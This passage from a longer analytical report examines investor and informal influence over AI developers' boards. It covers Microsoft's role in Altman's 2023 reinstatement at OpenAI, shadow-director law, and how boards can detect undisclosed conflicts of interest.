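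The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI's policy for years without a vote on its board, but that even in this case, the strongest available example, the influence stopped short of control. In 2024 the CMA had concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, and that Anthropic's UK business was too small for it to review Amazon's deal. Those two decisions came before most of the investments and contracts in the table above, so they are weak evidence about Anthropic today.

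### When an investor's partner is a director

Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture fund Spark Capital, joined Anthropic's board in May 2023, when Spark led an investment round in the company. Spark has reportedly invested $777 million in Anthropic, and its stake was worth about $7 billion around the time of the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

A fund partner who sits on a company's board has duties to both the fund and the company, and lawyers call such a person a *dual fiduciary*. The best-known Delaware case on this conflict, *Trados* (2013), concerned a struggling software company that its board had sold for $60 million. Venture funds held preferred shares, so they were paid first and received about $52 million. Managers shared $7.8 million, and the ordinary shareholders got nothing. The court found that the funds' directors had a conflict, because waiting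 could only help the ordinary shareholders while the funds bore most of the risk. It also found that the board had not properly considered the ordinary shareholders. The directors still won, because the court concluded that the ordinary shares had been worth nothing before the sale.

The *Trados* problem hardly exists at a company worth $1.5 trillion, where a fund has no reason to prefer a cheap, quick sale. Preferred shares also normally convert to common shares when a company lists. Spark's backers may still care more about the share price in the next year or two than about the next decade.

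Razavi's harder conflict is between Anthropic's value and its public purpose. If the company delayed a model for safety reasons and its value fell by 10%, Spark would lose $700 million. Partners in a venture fund commonly keep a fifth of the profits, so they could lose around $140 million of that themselves. Under Section 365 of the Delaware Code, owning shares in a public benefit corporation does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when the board balances profit against the public purpose. Without that rule, hardly any founder or investor could vote on such questions.

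On cloud contracts, however, Razavi is probably a useful check, though she has only one of the board's seven votes. Her fund, Spark, sells Anthropic no computing power, so it only loses when Anthropic overpays Amazon. The investors with a reason to overcharge Anthropic have no seat on the board.

### Could AI developers find the money elsewhere?

Defenders of these deals argue that nobody else could pay for the most advanced AI. In 2023 this was close to true. Anthropic had little revenue and needed thousands of scarce chips, which the cloud companies owned. When Amazon first invested, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had taken the money in a way that allowed it to put safety first. If Anthropic had refused, it would probably have been smaller and had less influence on how the technology developed, and Amazon would have found another partner.

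The argument about money has since weakened. Amazon and Google had put in about $41 billion by October 2026, at most 29% of the $141.1 billion that Anthropic had raised by June. Most of its capital came from other sources, including investment firms. The argument about computing power is still strong, because the companies with enough data centres are nearly all investors or competitors, and often both.

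A second defence is that having rival backers limits the power of each. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so a supplier that treated it badly would risk losing future orders. OpenAI had no comparable alternative in its early years. InterCapital agrees that the variety is real but points out that it also fixes Anthropic's computing bill in advance, while the company's income depends on how much customers use Claude.

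Anthropic's supply is also less varied than its number of suppliers suggests. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a joint agreement with Google and Broadcom for TPUs (Anthropic, 2026). Google owns the chips' design and software, Broadcom prepares the design for manufacturing, and TSMC makes the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027*. If the Broadcom leases are all for TPUs, Anthropic has committed more than $280 billion to TPUs through those leases and the Google contract, nearly a third of its total commitments of about $900 billion. Anthropic could use competition between Google and Broadcom to negotiate a lower price, but a fault in the TPU design would affect the chips it gets from both.

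Rival investors limit each other's influence only where their interests differ. Amazon would like Anthropic to use less of Google's cloud and Google would like it to use more, so neither is likely to get its way entirely. But both want Anthropic to keep growing and buying computing power. If the board wanted to pause model training, Anthropic would still have to make minimum payments to Amazon and Google averaging about $75 million a day.

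## Shadow boards and other influence without a seat

Amazon and Google influence Anthropic through contracts, which Anthropic's shareholders can read at least in part. People also steer companies through phone calls, friendships and threats to leave, which produce far fewer documents. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. That week is the best-documented case of such informal influence in AI, because Elon Musk's lawsuit made the participants' messages and sworn accounts public.

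### The UK test for a shadow director

Section 251 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006* defines a shadow director as a person whose directions or instructions a company's directors are "accustomed to act" on. A lawyer or accountant does not become one merely because the board follows their professional advice. A shadow director has some of a director's liabilities. For example, they must declare any interest they have in the company's deals, and a court can make them contribute to its debts if they let a doomed company go on trading. Witney traces the definition to an Act of 1917 in a paper on shadow directors' duties.

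The leading case on when advice becomes direction is *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another*, which lawyers usually spell *Deverell*. The government wanted to disqualify two men from running companies, although neither had a formal seat on the board. According to Vistra's *The Deverell case*, the trial judge thought that an outsider was a shadow director only if the board did as the outsider said and used no substantial judgement of its own.

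In January 2000 the Court of Appeal rejected this test as too narrow. Lord Justice Morritt reasoned that advice, like directions and instructions, is a form of guidance, so it can count too, unless a professional adviser gives it in that capacity. A board's surrender of its judgement to an outsider is good evidence that the outsider is a shadow director, but a court can find one without it. According to CMS's *Shadow directors*, the outsider must have real influence over the company's core activities, but not over everything it does. Walker Morris' *Directors' duties* notes that the outsider doesn't have to conceal their role.

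Later judgments limited who counts as a shadow director. In *Ultraframe v Fielding* (2005), the High Court held that the outsider must direct enough of the directors to carry a vote, and that a lender can protect itself by attaching conditions to its money without becoming a shadow director. Walker Morris also describes *Smithton v Naggar*, in which a company tried to recover its losses from a businessman who, it said, had acted as its director in all but name. The Court of Appeal upheld his win in 2014, reasoning that directors who consult someone, or even ask for his approval, may still be making the decision themselves.

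Suppose that Ruth's directors call a retired founder before every important vote. He is an adviser if they listen to him and sometimes do the opposite, but he is probably a shadow director if most of them habitually vote as he wishes, even if he phrases his wishes as suggestions. The word "accustomed" in the legal definition implies a habit, so a board that gives way completely to an outsider, but only once, probably has no shadow director.

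### Who controls the company in American law

Delaware has no equivalent of section 251. Its judges ask who in fact controls a company, but mostly look at shareholders, because a controlling shareholder owes duties to the others. In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), Alcatel owned 43.3% of Lynch Communication Systems. One of Alcatel's representatives told the other directors they had to do what Alcatel wanted, and they gave way. The Delaware Supreme Court treated Alcatel as the controller although it lacked a majority.

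Twenty years later, in litigation over KKR Financial, a Delaware judge held that an investment firm did not control a company whose daily business it managed under a contract. The firm owned less than 1% of the shares, and the judge reasoned that it was not the controller because it had no power over how the directors voted. The 2025 amendment to Delaware law excludes such outsiders even more clearly, because it requires a controller to hold at least a third of the votes. A supplier whose power comes from a computing contract would not meet that definition, whatever it threatened to do.

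In America, a plaintiff who wants to hold such an outsider liable therefore usually has to prove that the outsider knowingly helped the directors breach their duties. Musk made this claim against Microsoft. A January 2026 order, available on FindLaw, dismissed other parts of his case against the company, but this claim went to trial. The jury found that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict did not settle whether Microsoft had helped anyone breach a duty.

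### How an outsider steers a board

Most directors attend a few meetings a year and know mainly what the chief executive tells them, so whoever controls that information can shape a decision without arguing for it. An outsider who hears what happens in the boardroom can also react before the board decides. Influence over appointments lasts longer, because someone who picks like-minded directors rarely needs to instruct them afterwards.

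An investor's power to punish a board can influence even directors who owe nobody a favour. Suppose a company's directors believe that replacing Ruth, the chief executive, would be worth $50 million to the company. Its largest investor likes Ruth, and the directors think there is a one-in-five chance that the investor would withdraw if she left, which would cost the company $400 million. The expected loss of $80 million exceeds the $50 million gain, so careful directors keep her. They have put the company's interest first, as the duty of loyalty requires, and the investor has got its way without giving an instruction.

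### Why OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year but waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

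Three directors had left earlier that year. Had they stayed and sided with Altman and Brockman, the four who dismissed Altman would have lost the vote five to four. Two of the three, Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, left because of their own conflicts of interest, and their departures helped make the dismissal possible.

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

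The other directors complained mostly about what Altman had not told them. Zilis, who was on the board when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, testified that directors had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of any communication beforehand, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. According to Local News Matters (2026), Toner testified that she learned Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval, and that Altman told the directors GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review.

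McCauley also testified that Altman misled a fellow director about whether she wanted Toner removed, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

Directors were also concerned that Altman did not disclose possible financial conflicts of interest, and the alleged omissions included his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, as Field reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). Even if he gained nothing from the fund, the directors could not have judged that without knowing he owned it.

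Altman disclosed some of his interests. Zilis testified that when Altman proposed buying power from Helion, he and Brockman told the board about their stakes in the company and did not vote. She still had a bad feeling about the deal, which struck her as a "major bet on a speculative technology". The directors therefore knew about the Helion stakes, but they had no full list of holdings to check the next proposal against.

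Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Sutskever's deposition helps Altman's case somewhat. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the others involved. He admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. He also called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. These admissions weaken the memo more than they weaken Toner's and McCauley's complaints, which concerned what Altman had told them, or failed to tell them, directly.

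### Five days of pressure

The board announced the dismissal on Friday 17 November with almost no explanation. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, but Altman and Brockman phoned staff, and McCauley heard that they were describing an "evil coup". The directors made Murati interim chief executive, but she wanted them to justify the decision before she would defend it. Toner thought that only Murati could make the decision credible to the staff. She testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that her own position would shape the outcome.

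After the directors dismissed Altman and appointed Murati in his place, he followed their deliberations through her. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning the two exchanged 78 messages, in which she described the directors' mood, told him that they would not let him join their meeting, and said they had chosen the Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear to replace her.

Altman was also passing news to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and told Murati that Nadella was "anxious". When D'Angelo looked for a compromise, Altman and Nadella both told him it would not work.

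Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it already knew a lot about the company. Over its three investments, it obtained the right to place 20 of its own full-time employees there and to take part in "major decisions" that affected the commercial use of the technology, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

After Altman's dismissal, Microsoft offered to hire him, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them. An employee who resigns alone loses a job and probably some shares without changing anything. Microsoft's offer removed most of the risk of resigning, and a public letter, eventually signed by more than 750 people, showed how many others were ready to leave. With its licence to OpenAI's technology, Microsoft could have continued the work with the same staff if OpenAI had collapsed, and the directors could offer employees nothing comparable.

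The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, up from roughly $29 billion earlier in the year. An employee whose shares were worth $3 million at the new price would have had about $1 million at the old one, and might not have found a buyer. The signatures may still have been sincere, since many employees trusted Altman. But employees who threaten to resign give up little if the threat succeeds, and if this one succeeded, the sale could go ahead.

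The letter was partly coordinated. Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send it to the board, and she was its first signatory, although she had supplied the evidence against him. Other investors were pressing for his return, and some considered suing the directors. Press accounts describe informal advisers on Altman's side, including Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, and the investor Ron Conway. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reported that Toner later said a company lawyer had used an "intimidation" tactic on her. The lawyer had warned that directors could breach their duties by letting the company fall apart. Section 251 exempts professional advice of this kind, but the warning was still part of the pressure.

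Nadella denied in court that he had demanded Altman's return. He said Microsoft wanted clarity from the board and had prepared to hire the staff only if necessary, according to ABC7 News. The messages fit this account reasonably well, since Murati sent most of those between her and Nadella. She told Altman she was "hoping Satya can help undo this", and she asked Nadella for a public statement of support. But Microsoft's job offer put pressure on the directors even if he meant it as a precaution.

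Sutskever reversed his position on Monday and signed the letter. He testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called signing it "a Hail Mary". Asked whether he had worried about losing his shares, he said he was "not concerned". Those shares were worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also believed that OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers. He therefore had a financial reason not to damage the company further, though that does not make his testimony false, and much of it was unflattering to Altman.

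On Sunday the board declared that it stood firmly by its decision to remove Altman, and on Tuesday it reversed that decision. In between, the directors had seen the consequences of acting on their doubts but had learned nothing new about whether Altman was candid with them.

### Who chose the new directors

On 21 November, while still negotiating his return, Altman discussed possible directors by text with Nadella, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and its chief technology officer Kevin Scott. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reported that the full thread came out at the trial. Scott rejected Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, with a "strong, strong no". The group also dropped Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Nadella admitted in court that he objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

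Microsoft was trying to keep people with links to other suppliers of computing power off OpenAI's board. Greene and Gordon might have been especially useful when OpenAI later wanted to rent computing power from other companies.

Microsoft had much less success with its own candidates. According to Lopatto (2026), it suggested 14 names, but only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former Gates Foundation chief executive, joined the board, some months later. Nadella called the names "just suggestions" and said the board could have ignored them.

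Altman proposed a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but without a seat. Smith thought Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was too risky. Altman replied that he didn't much like the plan either but wanted to save the company, and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked to speak to Summers that night, and Summers joined the board.

Altman's question suggests that he thought he needed Microsoft's consent, or at least wanted it. Smith's doubts did not stop the appointment, which suggests that Altman did not need everyone's consent. Nobody can say whether the appointment would have gone ahead if Nadella had disliked Summers after the call.

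The outgoing directors also won some concessions. Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, noted that D'Angelo stayed on the board, Altman and Brockman lost their seats, and Altman faced an investigation. Microsoft received its observer seat, and Altman returned to the board in 2024.

Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the directors he suggested had a safety background. Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to ensure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up". This was a sensible priority for an investor with $13 billion in the company, but Toner and McCauley, who cared most about safety, were leaving a board whose charitable purpose was to make AI benefit humanity. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in the field,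 according to Piedmont Exedra.

The new board gave the investigation to a committee of Taylor and Summers, who hired the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the full report. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to the breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

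This conclusion can be reconciled with Toner's evidence, because her complaint that Altman had not told the truth about safety procedures was about trust, even though its subject was safety.

The choice of reviewers is harder to defend. Altman had proposed both men as directors, and a harsh verdict would have reopened a crisis they had joined the board to end. Sutskever, who had less reason than most to protect Altman, testified that he knew of nothing that cast doubt on their independence. Publishing the full report would have let outsiders judge for themselves.

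### Shivon Zilis and Elon Musk

For three years, one of OpenAI's directors had close ties to Musk, though his side at the trial presented Microsoft as the outsider that steered the board.

Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist, began advising OpenAI in 2016 and later worked for Musk at Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink. When Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, she asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly" with the other founders to keep information flowing, or begin to distance herself. She testified that he chose the first option. Altman invited her onto the board in 2020, knowing that she worked for Musk.

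In 2021 she had twins by IVF, with Musk as the father, and they agreed to keep this confidential. She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, only after a news outlet warned her that it was about to publish the story. Brockman testified that he found out from news reports, and that she reassured him by calling the relationship "platonic" (TechYes, 2026). The board considered whether she could remain a director and decided that she could.

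Her 2018 question is the strongest evidence against her, because she was offering to pass on information from inside OpenAI. But she asked it two years before she became a director. She testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk after joining the board, and nobody has produced a message that contradicts this.

Her 2023 vote for Microsoft's $10 billion investment also counts in her favor. Musk has since said that the deal "stole the charity", and a director who took instructions from him would hardly have voted for it, although he may not have objected at the time.

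Shivon Zilis left OpenAI's board after Musk began to build xAI early in 2023. She texted a friend that "there is nothing to be done" when the father of her children starts a competitor that will recruit from OpenAI, according to *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026). Asked in court about divided loyalties, she said her allegiance was to the best outcome of AI for humanity.

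A register of shareholdings would reveal little about this kind of tie. Zilis had no reported stake in a competitor, and Musk had no AI start-up to rival OpenAI until 2023, though he had considered hiring OpenAI's researchers for Tesla. Her conflict came from her family and her employer. The board knew about her employer from the start, but for at least the first half of 2022 it judged her independence without knowing about the children. If it had asked new directors to declare close personal ties as well as investments, she would have had to tell it about the children in 2021 or conceal them when asked directly.

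### Effective altruism and Anthropic

Altman's supporters in turn accused the directors who dismissed him of serving an outside movement, *effective altruism*. Its members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and many consider advanced AI a threat to humanity's survival. McCauley was a trustee of one of the movement's main charities, and Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the movement.

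The connection to OpenAI's board began with Holden Karnofsky. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which he led, granted OpenAI $30 million, and he took a seat on its board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI. The siblings later left to found Anthropic. Karnofsky, by then Daniela's husband, gave up his seat in 2021 because of the conflict of interest, and Toner joined the board later that year.

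Karnofsky was right to resign over a conflict of interest that affected nearly everything OpenAI did, but his resignation did not end the movement's presence on the board.

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned Sutskever about these links in 2025. She asked about an article that Toner had co-written in October 2023. He remembered it as praising Anthropic and thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He also recalled a meeting after Altman's dismissal at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner replied, in effect, that this could be consistent with the company's mission.

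That remark shocked many people, but a charity's directors owe loyalty to its purpose, not to the survival of a business it owns. If Toner sincerely thought that OpenAI had become dangerous, she was obliged to consider the possibility. A director's belief that AI is dangerous is not a conflict of interest at a charity that OpenAI's founders set up partly because they shared that belief. She would have had a conflict if she also wanted the movement's other favoured company to win.

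The talks with Anthropic are the best evidence for that suspicion. On Saturday 18 November, the day after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. They then spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever testified that Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks were brief. He was "very unhappy" about the idea. He said the other directors were more supportive, and that Toner seemed the most supportive.

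Toner publicly disputed Sutskever's account, according to Marketing AI Institute. In her own testimony, quoted in AI Chief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, she called the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* reported at the time that OpenAI's board made the approach, as part of an attempt to persuade Dario Amodei to become chief executive. The board approached at least three other executives about the job, including Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub.

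Several facts count against the idea that the directors removed Altman to hand OpenAI to Anthropic. They replaced him with Murati and then Shear. The push to dismiss Altman came largely from Sutskever, who opposed the merger, had little contact with Toner or McCauley in 2023, and had once supported removing Toner from the board. D'Angelo had no known role in the movement. Nobody has shown that any of the four directors owned shares in Anthropic.

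Still, Toner was discussing a merger with a company whose president was married to her former boss. She had a potential conflict, even if she had nothing to gain financially. Under the standard that OpenAI's critics apply to Altman, she should have told the other directors about the connection and let them lead the talks. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of her link to Open Philanthropy, which suggests that the board had not discussed it thoroughly.

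The movement had some influence over who sat on the board, through Karnofsky and the directors who shared his outlook. It had no money, contracts or staff it could withdraw to punish OpenAI, and there is no evidence that anyone in it told Toner or McCauley how to vote. Shared beliefs explain why the two directors took the safety complaints seriously, but they do not make the movement a shadow board.

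### When advice becomes control

Nadella told the court that he often provides suggestions. Most chief executives do the same, and they make better decisions by consulting former colleagues, investors and customers when the choice is difficult. Altman had a practical reason to consult Microsoft about the new board, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computing power and could not have recovered without its cooperation.

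Frequent contact is therefore poor evidence of control. Agreement isn't much better, since a board that gets good advice will agree with its adviser most of the time. Cases in which the directors wanted something else are more informative. If they can refuse and carry on as before, the adviser has only advised them. If they expect the company to lose money, computing power or staff if they refuse, he has some control over the decision, even if he offers his opinion politely.

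By this standard, the outsiders and the staff together controlled one decision at OpenAI in November 2023, the choice of chief executive. No single party could have forced it. Microsoft's job offer put pressure on the board only because the staff were willing to accept it, and the offer made the staff's threat to leave much less risky for them. It would be hard to call any of them a shadow director in the British sense, because the board did not habitually obey them and had just dismissed the chief executive without consulting them.

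The evidence that Microsoft went on to direct the new board is thin, and the UK's competition authority did not find that it had.

Altman's own position changed more. The board can still vote to dismiss him, but directors now have a good idea of what might follow, even if he never mentions it.

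## Finding undisclosed interests and informal control

In 2023, OpenAI's directors had no full list of Altman's investments. A board that wants such a list starts by asking people, then compares their answers with records written by others and has an auditor test the result. A journalist or a shareholder's lawyer has to work from public records, and rarely learns much more without an inside source or a court order.

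### Questionnaires

Listed companies commonly send their directors and officers an annual questionnaire about their shareholdings, outside jobs, board seats, relatives who work for suppliers, and payments from anyone who does business with the company. This brings out interests that honest people would not have thought to mention. It also creates a signed record, so someone who left out a holding cannot easily claim later that nobody asked.

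A questionnaire misses whatever a person hides, forgets or does not regard as an interest. Before the taxi-app company Lyft listed in 2019, one of its directors arranged for a shareholder to sell more than $400 million of Lyft stock to an investment vehicle, then found an investor to buy the shares from that vehicle. The director earned a seven-figure sum and did not tell Lyft, according to Intelligize's *SEC Getting Serious About Related Party Transaction Disclosures*. Lyft later settled charges by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, that it had failed to disclose the director's role.

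Telling colleagues about an interest informally is a poor substitute for disclosing it in writing. Greg Brockman owned shares in the chip maker Cerebras and had argued that OpenAI should buy it or merge with it, according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*. Asked in court whether this was a conflict of interest, he said he had told colleagues but not Musk directly, because "Elon is sometimes hard to get a hold of". His answer doesn't show which colleagues he told or whether they knew the size of his stake, both of which a form sent to every director would have settled.

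An annual form also goes out of date. Unless Altman had to report changes as they happened, a form he filled in at the start of 2025 could have left out Merge Labs, which he helped start that year.

### What listed companies must publish

Much of the questionnaire exists because of Item 404 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's disclosure rule for deals with insiders. The text in eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons* requires a company to describe a transaction if

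- the company is or will be a participant,
- the amount involved exceeds $120,000, and
- a related person has a direct or indirect material interest in it.

The disclosure requirement covers deals since the start of the last financial year and any the company is currently proposing. Related persons are directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and their immediate families. Family includes in-laws, stepchildren and anyone else in the household apart from tenants and employees. The company has to name the person, explain the interest and give its dollar value. It must also describe its policy for reviewing such deals and identify any deal that bypassed the policy.

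The $120,000 threshold is tiny for an AI developer that signs contracts worth billions. SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested raising it, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*, and Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the SEC has proposed dropping the stricter version of the rule for smaller companies. Neither change would matter much to such a developer.

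The rule's exemptions matter more. A person has no indirect material interest if their only tie is a seat on the other company's board, or if all the related persons together own less than 10% of it. Altman's stake of nearly a third in Helion is far above that limit. His $3.2 million of Cerebras shares was far below it, because Cerebras was worth billions. Even if OpenAI had been a listed company, it could have signed its $10 billion Cerebras contract without reporting anyone's shares, unless Brockman and other insiders owned much more.

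Amazon may fall outside the rule too, because the 5% test counts only voting shares and Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic has no votes. Anthropic described Amazon's contracts in its prospectus anyway. The rule also doesn't cover deals the company isn't part of, such as SoftBank's investment in Helion or the interest in his family office that Altman gave Brockman.

Item 404 does not cover private companies, because it applies to companies that file reports or register shares with the SEC. According to SEC staff guidance (2007), a company must make Item 404 disclosures when it files a Form S-1 for an initial public offering. The form must cover two more financial years than an annual disclosure.

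OpenAI's draft S-1 of June 2026 is confidential, so the public cannot read any related-party disclosures in it (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). In September Altman postponed the listing until OpenAI could make "confident safety decisions" (Marketplace, *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy*, 2026). He argued that listing now could push the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety (Mint, *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*, 2026).

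Even if that is a good reason to stay private, it doesn't justify keeping insiders' deals secret, since a private company can publish an Item 404 report whenever it likes. The usual argument for exempting private companies from disclosure rules is that their few expert backers can demand information for themselves. But OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Marketplace notes that university endowments and pension funds now invest in such companies long before they list.

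### Share registers and fund documents

A board can check what people write on disclosure forms against records kept by others. A company considering an investment can ask to see a start-up's list of shareholders. Stoke Space's list would presumably have shown Hydrazine, the Altman family office, whose own papers would have led to Altman and his husband. A question about shares held in Altman's own name would not have revealed the stake.

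Outsiders usually can't see shareholder lists, because Delaware does not publish shareholders' names. For listed companies, large holders must report their *beneficial ownership*, the power to vote or sell shares regardless of whose name they are in.

Beneficial ownership is based on control, so it can identify someone who doesn't profit from a fund, as with Altman and the OpenAI Startup Fund. It can also miss someone who has a financial interest but no control. Brockman had a share in the value of Altman's family office, but if Altman made its decisions, a register of who controlled the office's investments would have listed only Altman. To find Brockman's interest, a board would have needed the agreement that divided the office's profits.

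### Matching suppliers against interests

The next step is to compare everyone's known interests with the companies that the AI developer buys from, sells to or invests in. A computer can do this in minutes and find ties that nobody has noticed. Altman has stakes in about 400 companies and could easily be unaware that an OpenAI department had just hired one of them.

Matching suppliers to declared holdings is difficult mostly because companies go by more than one name. An invoice from Lattice would not match a declared stake in Degree, the company behind it, and Trialspark now trades as Formation Bio. Looser matching catches more of these cases but also produces more false matches. If OpenAI had 10,000 suppliers, checking them against 400 holdings would take 4 million comparisons, and an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce 40 false matches. A clerk could clear those in a day or two,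 so loose matching makes sense.

A search of payments alone would have missed Helion, because OpenAI had never bought any power from it. The company's list of counterparties has to include firms with which it has options, letters of intent or ongoing negotiations. The last group is likely to be the least complete, because negotiations can be secret.

### What auditors look for

Auditors of listed companies in the United States follow standards set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under one of these standards, *AS 2410*, the auditor asks managers to name the company's related parties and explain why the company dealt with a related party rather than an outsider. The auditor also asks other employees and the audit committee similar questions, reads the board's minutes, and checks whether the list of related parties is complete.

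For each significant deal, the auditor reads the contract and finds out whether the company followed its own approval rules or made an exception. The standard also lists warning signs, including prices far from the market rate, loans to borrowers who can't repay, unusual guarantees, and round trips in which two parties pay each other similar amounts. If the auditor suspects a hidden related party, the auditor must do more than ask managers about it.

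This procedure catches side agreements and odd payments that no questionnaire would reveal. It can miss a deal that the company recorded correctly but should never have made, because the auditor's job is to check whether the accounts are right. It is also less useful for finding interests that never appear in the company's books, such as SoftBank's stake in Helion.

AS 2410 helps explain why companies may not disclose whether an insider's terms were fair. If the financial statements say that a deal matched what unrelated parties would have agreed, the auditor must find evidence for it. Without enough evidence, the company must change the statement or accept a qualified or adverse opinion on its accounts. The PCAOB concedes that managers often can't know what unrelated parties would have agreed, except for routine purchases. SpaceX's silence about the terms of Valor's chip leases is therefore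 weaker evidence of a bad deal than it first appears, since a unique $7 billion lease has no obvious market price.

Better rules have had a measurable effect, but mostly on small companies. The standard took effect in December 2014 as AS 18. *Economic Consequences of Auditing Standards*, a working paper, compared American companies from 2011 to 2016 with similar Canadian companies not subject to it. The American companies reduced their related-party deals, especially loans, consulting fees and donations to insiders' charities. The paper found no significant change at large companies in the S&P 500, whose auditors had probably already been doing the work the standard required.

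Even good auditing standards depend on auditors who are willing to doubt their clients. *Deficiencies in Auditing Related-Party Transactions* examined 43 SEC cases against auditors and concluded that the failures came more from a lack of scepticism and care than from gaps in the rules.

### Reports from staff

Employees know things that contracts and ledgers don't record, such as who pushed for a deal and which objections the company ignored. For example, some OpenAI staff avoided the Slack channel about Helion, so their doubts were least likely to appear there, where an investigator would look first.

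A reporting channel works only if it leads to someone the chief executive can't dismiss or pressure, such as the chair of the audit committee or an outside law firm. Mira Murati's screenshots and Ilya Sutskever's disappearing email suggest that in 2023 two of the most senior people at OpenAI did not trust official channels. AS 2410 lists whistleblower records among the sources an auditor may consult, so a report can help even if the company has shelved it.

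Reports from staff miss what happens outside the office. Hardly anyone at OpenAI could have known about Brockman's interest in the family office. The people who noticed something odd about SoftBank's Helion deal worked for SoftBank and had no reason to call OpenAI's audit committee. Opening the reporting channel to suppliers and investors costs little and would at least allow such a call.

Some reports are mistaken or spiteful, so a board should check them before it relies on them, as Sutskever failed to do with Murati's.

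### Searching for paths between people

These records are more useful when a board combines them in a chart. Each person, fund and company is a point, and a line joins two points if one owns part of the other, works for it, lends to it, sits on its board, has a contract with it or is a close relative. The board can then search for short paths between the other side of a proposed deal and each person who will approve it.

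For SoftBank's investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, which the two companies were negotiating in early 2025, the board would first remove OpenAI from the chart, because every director is connected to SoftBank through OpenAI. The board would then mark every point one line away from SoftBank, then those two lines away, and finally those three lines away.

| Line | What connects them | Where a board could find it |
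|---|---|---|
| SoftBank – Helion | SoftBank's investment in Helion | Helion's list of shareholders, or a question to Altman |
| Helion – Altman | About a third of the shares, and the chair of its board | Altman's questionnaire |
| Helion – Brockman | Shares of unknown size | Brockman's questionnaire |
| Altman – his family office – Brockman | An interest worth $10 million in 2017 | The family office's agreements |

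The search reaches Altman in two steps, from SoftBank to Helion and from Helion to him. It also reaches Brockman in two steps if he already owned his Helion shares by then. If he didn't, the only path to him in the table takes four steps and runs through Altman and the family office, so a search limited to three steps would miss it.

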